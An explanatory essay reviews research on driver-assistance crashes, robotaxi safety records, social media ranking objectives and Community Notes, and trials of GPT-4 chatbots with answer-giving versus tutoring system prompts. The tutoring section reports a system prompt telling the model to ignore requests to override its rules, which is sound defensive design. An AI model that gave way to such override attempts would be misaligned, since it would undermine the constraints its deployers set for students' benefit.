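The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes in the United States but cannot regulate carmakers. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) draws on decades of research showing that people are bad at staying alert while watching a machine that seldom requires them to act. Their minds wander because nothing happens. A driver whose car has handled the same straight road a hundred times also has some reason to expect it to do so again, and some drivers then pick up a phone. Knowing how the system works is not enough to prevent this, since lack of familiarity was not a factor in any of the partial automation crashes the NTSB has investigated.

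Making a driver-assistance system more reliable can cause more crashes if the driver pays less attention as a result. In an invented example, a system meets a hazard it can't handle once every 1,000 miles, and the driver fails to catch 1 in 100 of these, so the car crashes once every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the system so that it fails only once every 10,000 miles. If the driver becomes so inattentive that they miss 1 failure in 5, the car will crash once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

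The NTSB cites evidence that drivers spent considerably more time on other activities when using one carmaker's newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than when using its older one. The research measured attention, so it does not show whether crashes also increased.

Misplaced trust also varies by brand. In an IIHS survey of owners from three carmakers, the share comfortable treating partial automation as full self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%. Different brands attract different buyers, but names and advertising probably matter too. Kidd points to an earlier survey that linked names like "Autopilot" to mistaken beliefs about how much of the driving a system could do.

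One remedy is to give the driver more to do. Some systems let drivers make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* reports an IIHS finding that drivers using these systems are more likely to stay engaged. According to the NTSB, shared steering also makes the car wander slightly within its lane, and drivers who notice this rely on the system less. Less precise steering could therefore make the car safer overall.

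### Two Ford crashes

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda on a highway in San Antonio at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing their drivers. Both Fords were in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked.

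BlueCruise uses a camera to track the driver's eyes and warns the driver after five seconds of looking away from the road. But a glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In the last five seconds, the San Antonio driver looked at the road in three short glances totaling one second, and the system classed the driver as attentive.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, is stricter. To get top marks, a system must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which exceeds that limit. It is uncertain whether another warning would have helped, because the driver had already received two in those 30 seconds.

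In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver facing forward with a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a volunteer in the same position in another Mach-E and found that the system counted looking at the phone as looking at the road. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol.

Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and cause sudden braking. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Emergency braking was still on, but Ford did not expect it to recognise a stopped car at that speed in the dark. The driver was therefore the main protection against hitting a stopped car, but was using a mode that made it easier to stop watching the road.

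The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to drivers who relied too much on the automation and did not respond. Drivers could switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise and set its speed up to 20 mph above the limit. The NTSB asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and to limit speeding more strictly. It also asked for driver monitoring that adds up short distractions and distinguishes a look at the road from a look at a phone. Most of these proposals would change the interface and settings but not the car's ability to steer and brake.

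Two crashes can't show how often this happens, or whether the same people would have crashed while driving manually. The Philadelphia driver might well have crashed anyway. Federal records don't show this either, because carmakers report only the crashes they learn about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. Tesla accounts for about 85% of reported incidents with partial automation, largely because its cars transmit crash data automatically.

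### Waymo's crash record

In 2024 Kidd wrote that nobody knew whether driverless fleets were safe. In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies reported minor incidents that ordinary drivers often don't. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that, until a rule change in 2025, a company had to report even a car that scraped its underside entering a parking lot. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation off. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and kept the roughly 22% that a reasonable person would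 have reported to the police.

After the exclusions, 64 crashes remained over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. The human rate was 4.06 per million, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded nearly 140 Waymo crashes. The method may even favour human drivers, since many don't report crashes that a reasonable person would.

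Waymo's crash rate varied by city. It was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though on a small sample. The overall figure therefore depends on where the fleet drove, and may not hold in a new city.

Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, a much larger reduction than emergency braking achieves. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, which counts against the worry that robotaxis cause rear-end collisions by braking unexpectedly.

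The comparison is with the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk or tired and often has an older car. A sober driver in a new car with emergency braking would be harder to beat. Counting crashes per passenger-mile would also shrink Waymo's advantage to roughly 40%, because its cars drive some miles empty. That estimate assumes that human drivers carry an average of 1.4 people and never drive empty.

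The IIHS data end in 2024, but Waymo (2026) published its own analysis in June, covering more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, close to the 81% the IIHS found, and 94% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. The company estimates that it avoided 47 of these most serious crashes, which implies that it had about 3 where human drivers would have had 50. With so few cases, the exact percentage is uncertain, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

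### Driverless service had to wait for the capability

These studies do not establish that removing the human makes automation safer, because driverless cars are also more capable than cars with partial automation. A Waymo car has far more elaborate sensors than a Mach-E and operates only where the company has decided it can handle the conditions. If Ford had removed the driver from BlueCruise, nobody would have been there to brake for a stopped car on the highway.

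In driving automation, capability determined which forms of deployment were possible. A supervised system can go on sale while it still makes frequent mistakes, as long as drivers catch most of them, but a driverless car has to be safe enough without a driver to correct it. The human rate in the IIHS study is about one police-reported crash every 246,000 miles, so a driverless car that crashes more often than that makes the roads more dangerous, however well its owner runs the service. The project that became Waymo began at Google in 2009 and did not offer driverless rides to the public until 2020.

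### One company's software with and without a supervisor

A cleaner test would compare the same software on the same streets with and without a person supervising it. Tesla comes closest to providing one. It sells car owners Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is partial automation. Since June 2025 it has also run a robotaxi service in Austin, at first with safety monitors in the cars.

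Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of the company's own studies, reports that cars using supervised FSD had 40–69% fewer major collisions than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla argues that this is the fairest comparison because all the cars belong to the same fleet and record data in the same way. The comparison also separates types of road. But owners choose when to switch the system on, and they may well drive the hardest stretches themselves. When an owner takes over in time to prevent a crash, that also counts in the software's favor.

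The robotaxis seem to do much worse. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) compares this with Tesla's estimate that typical drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles.

These figures don't show that the software is safe with an owner and dangerous in a taxi. The robotaxi count includes minor crashes, while the figure for owners covers major ones, and the taxis operate in a city, where driving is harder. Most importantly, the Austin taxis still had safety monitors until late January, so they too were supervised. Tesla had not published how often those monitors prevented a crash, according to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*. That number would help show what the software would have done alone.

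In July, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the earlier crash rate, the robotaxis would have had about seven crashes over that distance, but some or all could have been too minor for Tesla to call notable.

The Cybercab, a car Tesla built for the service, then had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened in driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less, while the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver on board. The injuries probably happened in the supervised cars because those cars were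 going faster, so a simple count of injuries would make supervised cars look more dangerous than driverless ones.

Waymo's records could allow a better comparison. Of its 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 25 happened while a person was supervising the automation. The IIHS gives no mileage for those cars, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Even with the mileage, the comparison would be imperfect, because the supervisors were Waymo staff rather than ordinary owners, and a company has good reason to keep a person in the car on the streets where it trusts the software least.

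## What a feed's ranking system is told to maximise

Social media feeds allow closer comparisons than cars do, because a platform can change what its ranking maximises while keeping the users, the posts and most of the software the same. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that most large platforms maximise engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent, because they depend on advertising revenue.

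### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes four stages. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts seem to match the user's interests. Machine-learning models then predict how the user would react to each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, unsafe or already seen, and finally the system mixes the ranked posts with advertisements.

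The order comes from a weighted sum of the predicted reactions:

score = (reply weight × chance of a reply) + (like weight × chance of a like) + …

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that X's 2023 code gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the reply weight to 5.0. Li and Gao point out that predicting a reaction is a forecasting task, whereas the weight on it is the platform's judgment of what the reaction is worth. The prediction is a matter of capability, and the weight is part of the deployment form.

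Suppose the system has to rank two posts and can also predict how likely people in both parties are to approve of each. Post A insults the other party, and post B reports on a new arthritis drug. All the figures are invented.

| Invented example | Reply | Like | Cross-party approval | Score with weights 15, 1, 0 | Score with weights 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | **1.30** | 0.40 |
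| Post B | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.42 | **1.32** |

With the first set of weights, post A scores 15 × 0.08 + 1 × 0.10 = 1.30 and ranks first. With the second set, post B ranks first, scoring 1.32 to post A's 0.40. The predictions are the same in both cases, so more accurate predictions would only make each feed better at delivering the kind of post its weights favour.

A modest change of weights would not have been enough to displace post A. If cross-party approval has no weight, post A stays ahead until the weight on a reply falls below a third of the weight on a like. Cutting the reply weight as X did, from 13.5 to 5.0, would still leave post A well ahead.

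Li and Gao found something similar in a simulation. They rebuilt X's 2023 recommender, calibrated it on posts from the 2024 American election, and measured how much exposure went to posts linking to low-credibility websites. Changing the weights on different kinds of engagement did little to reduce that exposure relative to other posts, and sometimes increased it. The recommender scores a post by adding up its weighted predicted engagement, so many predicted likes can make up for few predicted replies, and low-credibility posts drew relatively few replies. Li and Gao therefore propose scaling down a post's whole score when its predicted replies and quotations fall below a threshold. In the simulation, this moved exposure away from low-credibility sources without reducing engagement.

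Li and Gao's proposal assumes that a reply is a sign of thought, but people may also reply out of annoyance. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average rank correlation of 0.30). Among those posts, the ones X promoted ran slightly against users' values (−0.15), more so for Democrats than for Republicans. People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but the posts they replied to matched their values much less, and for Democrats ran slightly against them. Perhaps people reply to posts they object to, and the system learns to show them more of these. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from 961 reactions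 by 149 people, and only about 7% of the reactions were replies. If the explanation is right, Li and Gao's threshold could promote quarrels as easily as discussion.

Outsiders can check only part of this on the real system. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in X's 2025 release where the running code depends on a model, list or setting that X did not publish. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

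The two-post example also assumes that the platform can predict cross-party approval. A model can learn from users' likes, but X does not ask users which party they support. X's fact-checking system works without that information.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes lets users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X displays the notes that pass. Until the end of February 2022, X used a majority rule: a note passed if at least 84% of raters called it helpful. X then switched to bridging, which favours notes that win approval from people who usually disagree.

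The system works out who usually disagrees from the ratings alone. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out the formula:

predicted rating = global mean + user term + note term + (user factor × note factor)

The global mean is the general level of ratings, and the user term is higher for people who rate generously. The rater's factor and the note's factor are positions on a single line with zero in the middle. Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. After these are accounted for, the note term measures how helpful people find the note, whatever their viewpoint. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the ratings people gave. The technique is called matrix factorization because it summarises a huge, mostly empty table, or matrix, of ratings with a couple of numbers for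 each row and column.

X bases its decision on the note term, which must reach about 0.40, and on some further checks. An invented example shows why this rewards agreement. In it, "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the global mean is 0.5, and the user terms are zero. Of 100 raters, 90 belong to a camp with a factor of +1 and 10 to a camp with a factor of −1.

| Invented example | Helpful, large camp | Helpful, small camp | Helpful overall | Note term | Note factor |
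|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shared note | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.4 | 0 |

The majority rule would publish both notes, since each has 90% approval. But for the partisan note, the formula reproduces the ratings exactly with a note term of zero, giving 0.5 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 in the large camp and 0.5 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 in the small one. Shared viewpoint accounts for all of its support. The shared note averages 0.9 in both camps, so viewpoint explains none of its support and the note term has to be 0.4. Only the shared note passes. In practice, the fitting procedure also penalises large values, and large note terms more heavily than large factors, so it attributes approval to viewpoint wherever possible.

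Film services have long used the same formula, with films instead of notes and a factor that might represent a taste for horror. A film service recommends what a particular viewer is likely to enjoy, so it uses the whole prediction, including the product of the factors. If the two notes were films, it would offer the large camp the partisan one, with a predicted rating of 1.0, ahead of the shared one at 0.9. Community Notes would make the opposite choice from the same data and fitted numbers, which is about as close as a matched comparison can get on paper.

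The change of purpose also changes what counts as a good model. A film service can adjust the number of factors until its predictions improve, but in Community Notes that number limits which disagreements the system can detect, and X's models use only one factor. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that people disagree along at least two lines. One is left against right, and they interpret the other as trust in institutions, such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two people who vote for the same party can still disagree about whether to believe a health agency. If both accept a note, it has bridged a divide that X's formula does not represent.

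They then found that, among heavily rated notes that hardly divided people by party, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest out on it. Some of the rejected notes may have been worse, since their note terms stayed low even when the model had two factors.

### What the notes achieve

Notes seem to work when they appear. In A/B tests, which show a feature to some users and withhold it from others, people who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025).

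Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, cite estimates that only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed Community Note display one, on average 26 hours after the post. Reposts on X have a half-life of about six hours. If they keep halving at that rate, about 95% of the sharing is over by the time an average note appears. Bridging causes only part of the delay, because somebody has to write the note first. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), the median note was written 9.7 hours after the post, while the first ordinary comment correcting the post typically came within about six minutes.

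The notes also do not seem to reduce how often corrected users go on to post misleading content (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026).

A rule that requires agreement from both camps also needs enough raters in each. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide, but the Greek figure would be 11.68% if Greek notes received as many ratings as others. Of the languages they examined, only Hindi stayed below the global rate after this adjustment. A small minority of raters casts most of the ratings, and Andreou and Sirivianos cite a simulation in which small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared. Bridging protects against a one-sided majority, but a few people could still get around it by learning to rate as if they belonged to both sides.

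The 2022 rule change may also have affected how people behaved. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. Contributors split less cleanly into two opposing groups after it (a score for this fell from 0.74 to 0.65), but the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Bertani and colleagues suggest this is because contributors had to earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the eventual verdict, and spotting a flaw takes less work than checking a source.

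This is fairly good evidence because the date of the switch is known, but no similar product kept the old rule and could serve as a comparison. The pool of contributors was also growing, though the pattern held among people active in both periods. It is less clear whether the notes themselves improved. Independent evaluators gave higher average marks to 80 notes from after the switch than to 80 from before it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

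### Re-ranking people's own feeds

Community Notes affects only a small part of what people see on X. Researchers studying how an objective affects a whole feed have mostly focused on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. They usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023, the researchers collected the top ten posts in the ranked feeds of 806 users and the ten latest posts from accounts they followed, then asked the users about each post. The ranked posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political party (0.24), and made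 users feel worse about that party (0.17). Users valued the ranked posts very slightly more overall, but valued the political posts among them less than those in the chronological feed.

Milli and colleagues then re-sorted the same 20 or so posts by what each user said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and posts from the other side became rarer. A variant that broke ties against hostile posts avoided that problem. So giving people what they say they want is a different objective from both engagement and bridging.

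Those were reactions to single posts, which may fade within minutes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing a feed alters feelings people still report after they stop scrolling. The study, which *Science* published in 2025, covered 1,256 American X users for ten days in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which looked for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity and support for political violence. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more to others'.

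People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than a control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates had wide uncertainty ranges (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first). Likes, reposts and time on X did not measurably change, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

As in the GPT-4o conspiracy experiment, one technology moved people in opposite directions depending on the objective researchers gave it. The shifts were far smaller here, though, and the extension only adjusted a feed that X had already ranked for engagement. The experiment also depended on capability, because an objective is of little use in ranking until a system can measure it. Piccardi and colleagues say that earlier researchers struggled to test this kind of content directly, and that language models made it possible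 to score posts for it in real time.

### Five rankers for six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to keep the platforms' usual ranking of their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to get one of five alternatives, which a browser extension applied from September 2024 to February 2025.

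One ranker raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another did the same and also lowered posts containing insults or moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a liberal figure taking a conservative position. A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. The last inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings.

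Taken together, the five rankers reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap on the feeling thermometer narrowed by about 1.5 degrees because people warmed to the other side and cooled toward their own. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

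Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise suggests that X's own ranking was not the best possible at holding attention, since the change ignored attention. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, a larger shift than the one in polarization. The news and stereotype rankers accounted for most of this decline. The ranker that lowered insults and outrage reduced polarization by 0.042 SD with no significant loss in experience.

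Only that ranker and the news ranker (0.044 SD) significantly reduced polarization on their own. The ranker closest to the cross-party weight in the two-post example did not, although its estimate was in the same direction and the trial was too small to distinguish the effects of the five rankers. The pooled result also calls for some caution because the researchers tested ten main outcomes at the 5% threshold. If the rankers had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The evidence for a real effect is stronger because Piccardi and colleagues had already found a change of similar size.

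### Turning the algorithm on and off

Other experiments have compared a platform's ranking with a chronological feed, which lists the latest posts from accounts a person follows. In the best known, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test changes to both platforms during the 2020 American election. In separate trials, they made feeds chronological, removed reshared posts on Facebook, and showed people less from like-minded sources. The changes altered what people saw, and the chronological feed cut the time they spent, but none had a detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

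For several years these null results were the strongest evidence that feed algorithms matter less than critics say, but a later experiment on X complicates that conclusion. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. As in the Meta studies, switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on people's politics. But among the quarter of participants who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, it made people 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

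The results probably differed because the algorithmic feed changed whom people followed. Those who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so much of what the algorithm had brought them stayed in their feeds. If the same thing happened on Facebook and Instagram, the Meta studies tested whether removing the algorithm undoes its influence, but could not show whether it had any influence in the first place.

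Another possibility is that the two groups were different kinds of people. Everyone on the chronological feed had deliberately turned off the default, and people who do that may react differently to what they see. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for personality.

The experiment also isolates the effect of the ranking objective less well than the re-ranking trials do, because switching on X's algorithm adds posts from strangers as well as reordering the rest. A shift to the political right is neither a harm nor a benefit in itself. Affective polarization, which most people would call harmful, did not change in either direction.

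### The case that feeds matter less

Gauthier and colleagues' result weakens the argument from the Meta studies, but there are other reasons to doubt that ranking does much damage. People choose whom to follow, and those choices shape a feed before any ranking begins. Milli and colleagues describe research which found that people often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, after critics had blamed the site's recommendations. Stray and colleagues cite several studies in which most users seldom saw untrustworthy content. A study's timing may also matter. In the model used in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed reduced engagement on average but increased it in about a third of the months, so experimental results from one election season may not hold for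 the next.

The point about choice is the strongest of these, but it is only partly right. If an algorithm affects whom people follow, as it seems to have done on X, some of what looks like free choice is a delayed effect of the ranking.

The null results also support a narrower conclusion than people often draw from them. A chronological feed does not maximise anything. It shows the latest posts from followed accounts, whether or not they are hostile. That such a feed did not reduce polarization is weak evidence about what a feed that ranks for cross-party approval would do. The trials that lowered the ranking of hostile posts found small effects.

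### How much a small effect matters

An effect of 0.027 SD is tiny for an individual. It would move a person at the median past about 1% of other people. Very different patterns can also produce the same average. A mean shift of 1.5 degrees could come from everyone shifting by 1.5 degrees, or from one person in ten shifting by 15 and the rest not at all.

Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the long-term trend. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the rankers reversed about two and a half years of the rise. But a one-time reduction doesn't change the causes of the trend, and if those continued, the gap would return to its earlier size in about two and a half years. On the other hand, a ranking change costs little per user and can run indefinitely. One-off exercises, such as watching a video or talking to someone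 from the other party, reduce the gap by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect wears off.

The benefit of reducing affective polarization is also uncertain. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some political scientists find little connection between it and support for violence or undemocratic behaviour, and their own trial changed affective polarization without changing support for violence.

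The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that a platform would get larger effects than the trial did. The trial's extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones. People who become less polarized also share less polarizing material, so the change should spread to their friends. Above all, creators would adapt. A few thousand participants across three platforms are too few to affect what a politician or journalist posts, but if a whole platform stopped rewarding insults, people who post them for attention would have a reason to try something else.

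The argument about phones is fairly safe, because it only requires that more exposure has more effect. The trials offer no direct evidence for the other two, but Community Notes provides a little. After X told contributors about the new rule in a banner, they divided less along party lines, as one would expect if people adapt to an objective. They also became more negative, which nobody had intended. Creators might likewise learn to write posts that a classifier scores as compassionate but readers find smug.

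If creators adapt, the trials have probably also underestimated the harm that engagement ranking does, because for years its rewards have shaped what people post, including the posts that appear in chronological feeds. A laboratory study shows how the ranking itself can spread such effects from one user to another. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, had hundreds of people choose from lists of news articles, and each person's choices changed the list that later people saw. People with extreme views were the most likely to highlight an article as well as click on it. When highlights counted heavily in the ranking and people on the left, centre and right had separate lists, the favourites of the most extreme readers rose to the top, and more moderate readers on the same side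 then clicked on them too. A trial that changes only one person's feed would miss this effect. The study measured what people read but not whether their beliefs changed.

Only a platform can test the full effect, by changing the objective for everyone in some countries or regions but not in others. Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are instead building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will offer feeds of this kind to users of Bluesky, a smaller rival of X. The people who choose such a feed will probably already be less hostile than average, and creators will have little reason to adapt to it unless very many users choose it.

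## Chatbots that give students answers and chatbots that tutor them

Anyone who deploys a language model can change how it responds to users by rewriting its system prompt. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how such a change affects students. In the trial, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, two groups used GPT-4 through the same chat window, and only the system prompts differed.

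### One model with two prompts

Nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school took part in the experiment in the autumn of 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without laptops or notes. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had practised. The sessions differed only in the practice period, for which the researchers randomly assigned some classes to a chatbot called GPT Base and some to one called GPT Tutor, while the rest had only their textbooks and notes.

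An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces both prompts. GPT Base's prompt told the model to tutor the student through the problem on the screen, but also to follow the student's instructions carefully, so students who asked for the answer usually got one. GPT Tutor's prompt told the model to ask for the student's work first, give small hints, never reveal the full solution, and ignore requests to override these rules. It also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

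| Average score out of 100, adjusted for earlier grades | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (+48%) | 26.7 (−17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (+127%) | 31.7 (−1%) |

GPT Base raised practice scores by about half but then left students worse at doing similar problems alone. The size of the harm is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from roughly 3% to 30%. An unadjusted comparison that the researchers had registered in advance puts it at about 11%.

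In this case, changing the deployment form to GPT Tutor removed this harm but produced no measurable gain. The plausible range for the tutor's effect runs from about 9% below the control group to 7% above, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. A school that relied on practice scores would have been badly misled, because those scores more than doubled with a tutor that taught students no measurably more than a textbook did.

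### Copied answers

GPT Base could have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods or by letting them skip the work. The first was a real possibility because GPT-4 was not good at these problems. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time.

The chat logs show that students appear to have used GPT Base to skip work. In 36% of their opening messages to it in the last session, they asked for the answer, and in another 26% they just repeated the text of the question. With GPT Tutor, the most common opening message by then was an attempted answer. Students also sent GPT Tutor more messages and spent 13% more time with it.

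The effects of GPT Base's errors also suggest that students copied its answers without learning any method, right or wrong. Practice scores fell on problems it tended to get wrong, and fell about as much for arithmetic slips as for faulty reasoning, although students who were following the steps should have caught more of the arithmetic slips. If students had learned wrong methods from GPT Base's faulty reasoning, they should have scored lower on the matching exam problems, but their scores were not measurably lower. They relied on the chatbot even though it was wrong about half the time, whereas drivers under partial automation stop paying attention because failures are rare.

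Students who had used GPT Base did not notice the harm, and rated their learning and exam performance about as highly as the control group did. GPT Tutor students believed they had done better on the exam, although they had not. In return for AI help, GPT Base students were willing to give up about two more minutes of exam time than the control group, and GPT Tutor students nearly four more. A school or company that relied on student satisfaction to judge them would probably have kept either chatbot.

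### Hints and correct solutions

The two prompts differed in the information they supplied as well as in how they had the chatbot help students. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and gave hints, while GPT Base gave students full answers, which were often wrong. Separating the effects of these differences would require two more groups, one with a chatbot that had the solutions and gave them to students, and one with a chatbot that gave hints without having the solutions.

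One of Bastani and colleagues' statistical models gives a rough estimate of how much GPT Base's wrong answers mattered, because it lets each chatbot's effect vary with how often GPT Base got a problem wrong. For problems GPT Base always got right, the model predicts a practice gain of 36 points with GPT Base and 34 with GPT Tutor, so wrong answers account for essentially all of the difference in practice scores. On the exam, the predicted effects for those same problems are −3.5 points with GPT Base and +2.9 with GPT Tutor, a gap at least as large as the overall one. Neither exam effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the practice and exam results together suggest that the tutor's information helped students during practice and its refusal to give answers protected them on the exam.

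A later experiment nearly supplies one of the missing groups. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model's prompt contained each problem's solution, and the model was allowed to give it, so participants could type "answer?" and get a correct reply. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more alone. People who had used it solved 57% of those, compared with 74% in a control group that never had it.

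That gap is probably too large. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying answers. A second experiment, with a final sample of 585 people, screened them with a test beforehand instead. The AI group solved 71% of the last three problems and the control group 77%, a smaller but still statistically significant difference, so the harm evidently occurs even when the AI's answers are correct.

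Liu and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that AI makes people less persistent. Participants could skip problems, and those who had lost the assistant skipped more. In the first experiment they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group. In the second the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants received a flat fee whether or not their answers were right, so some may have skipped out of annoyance at losing the tool.

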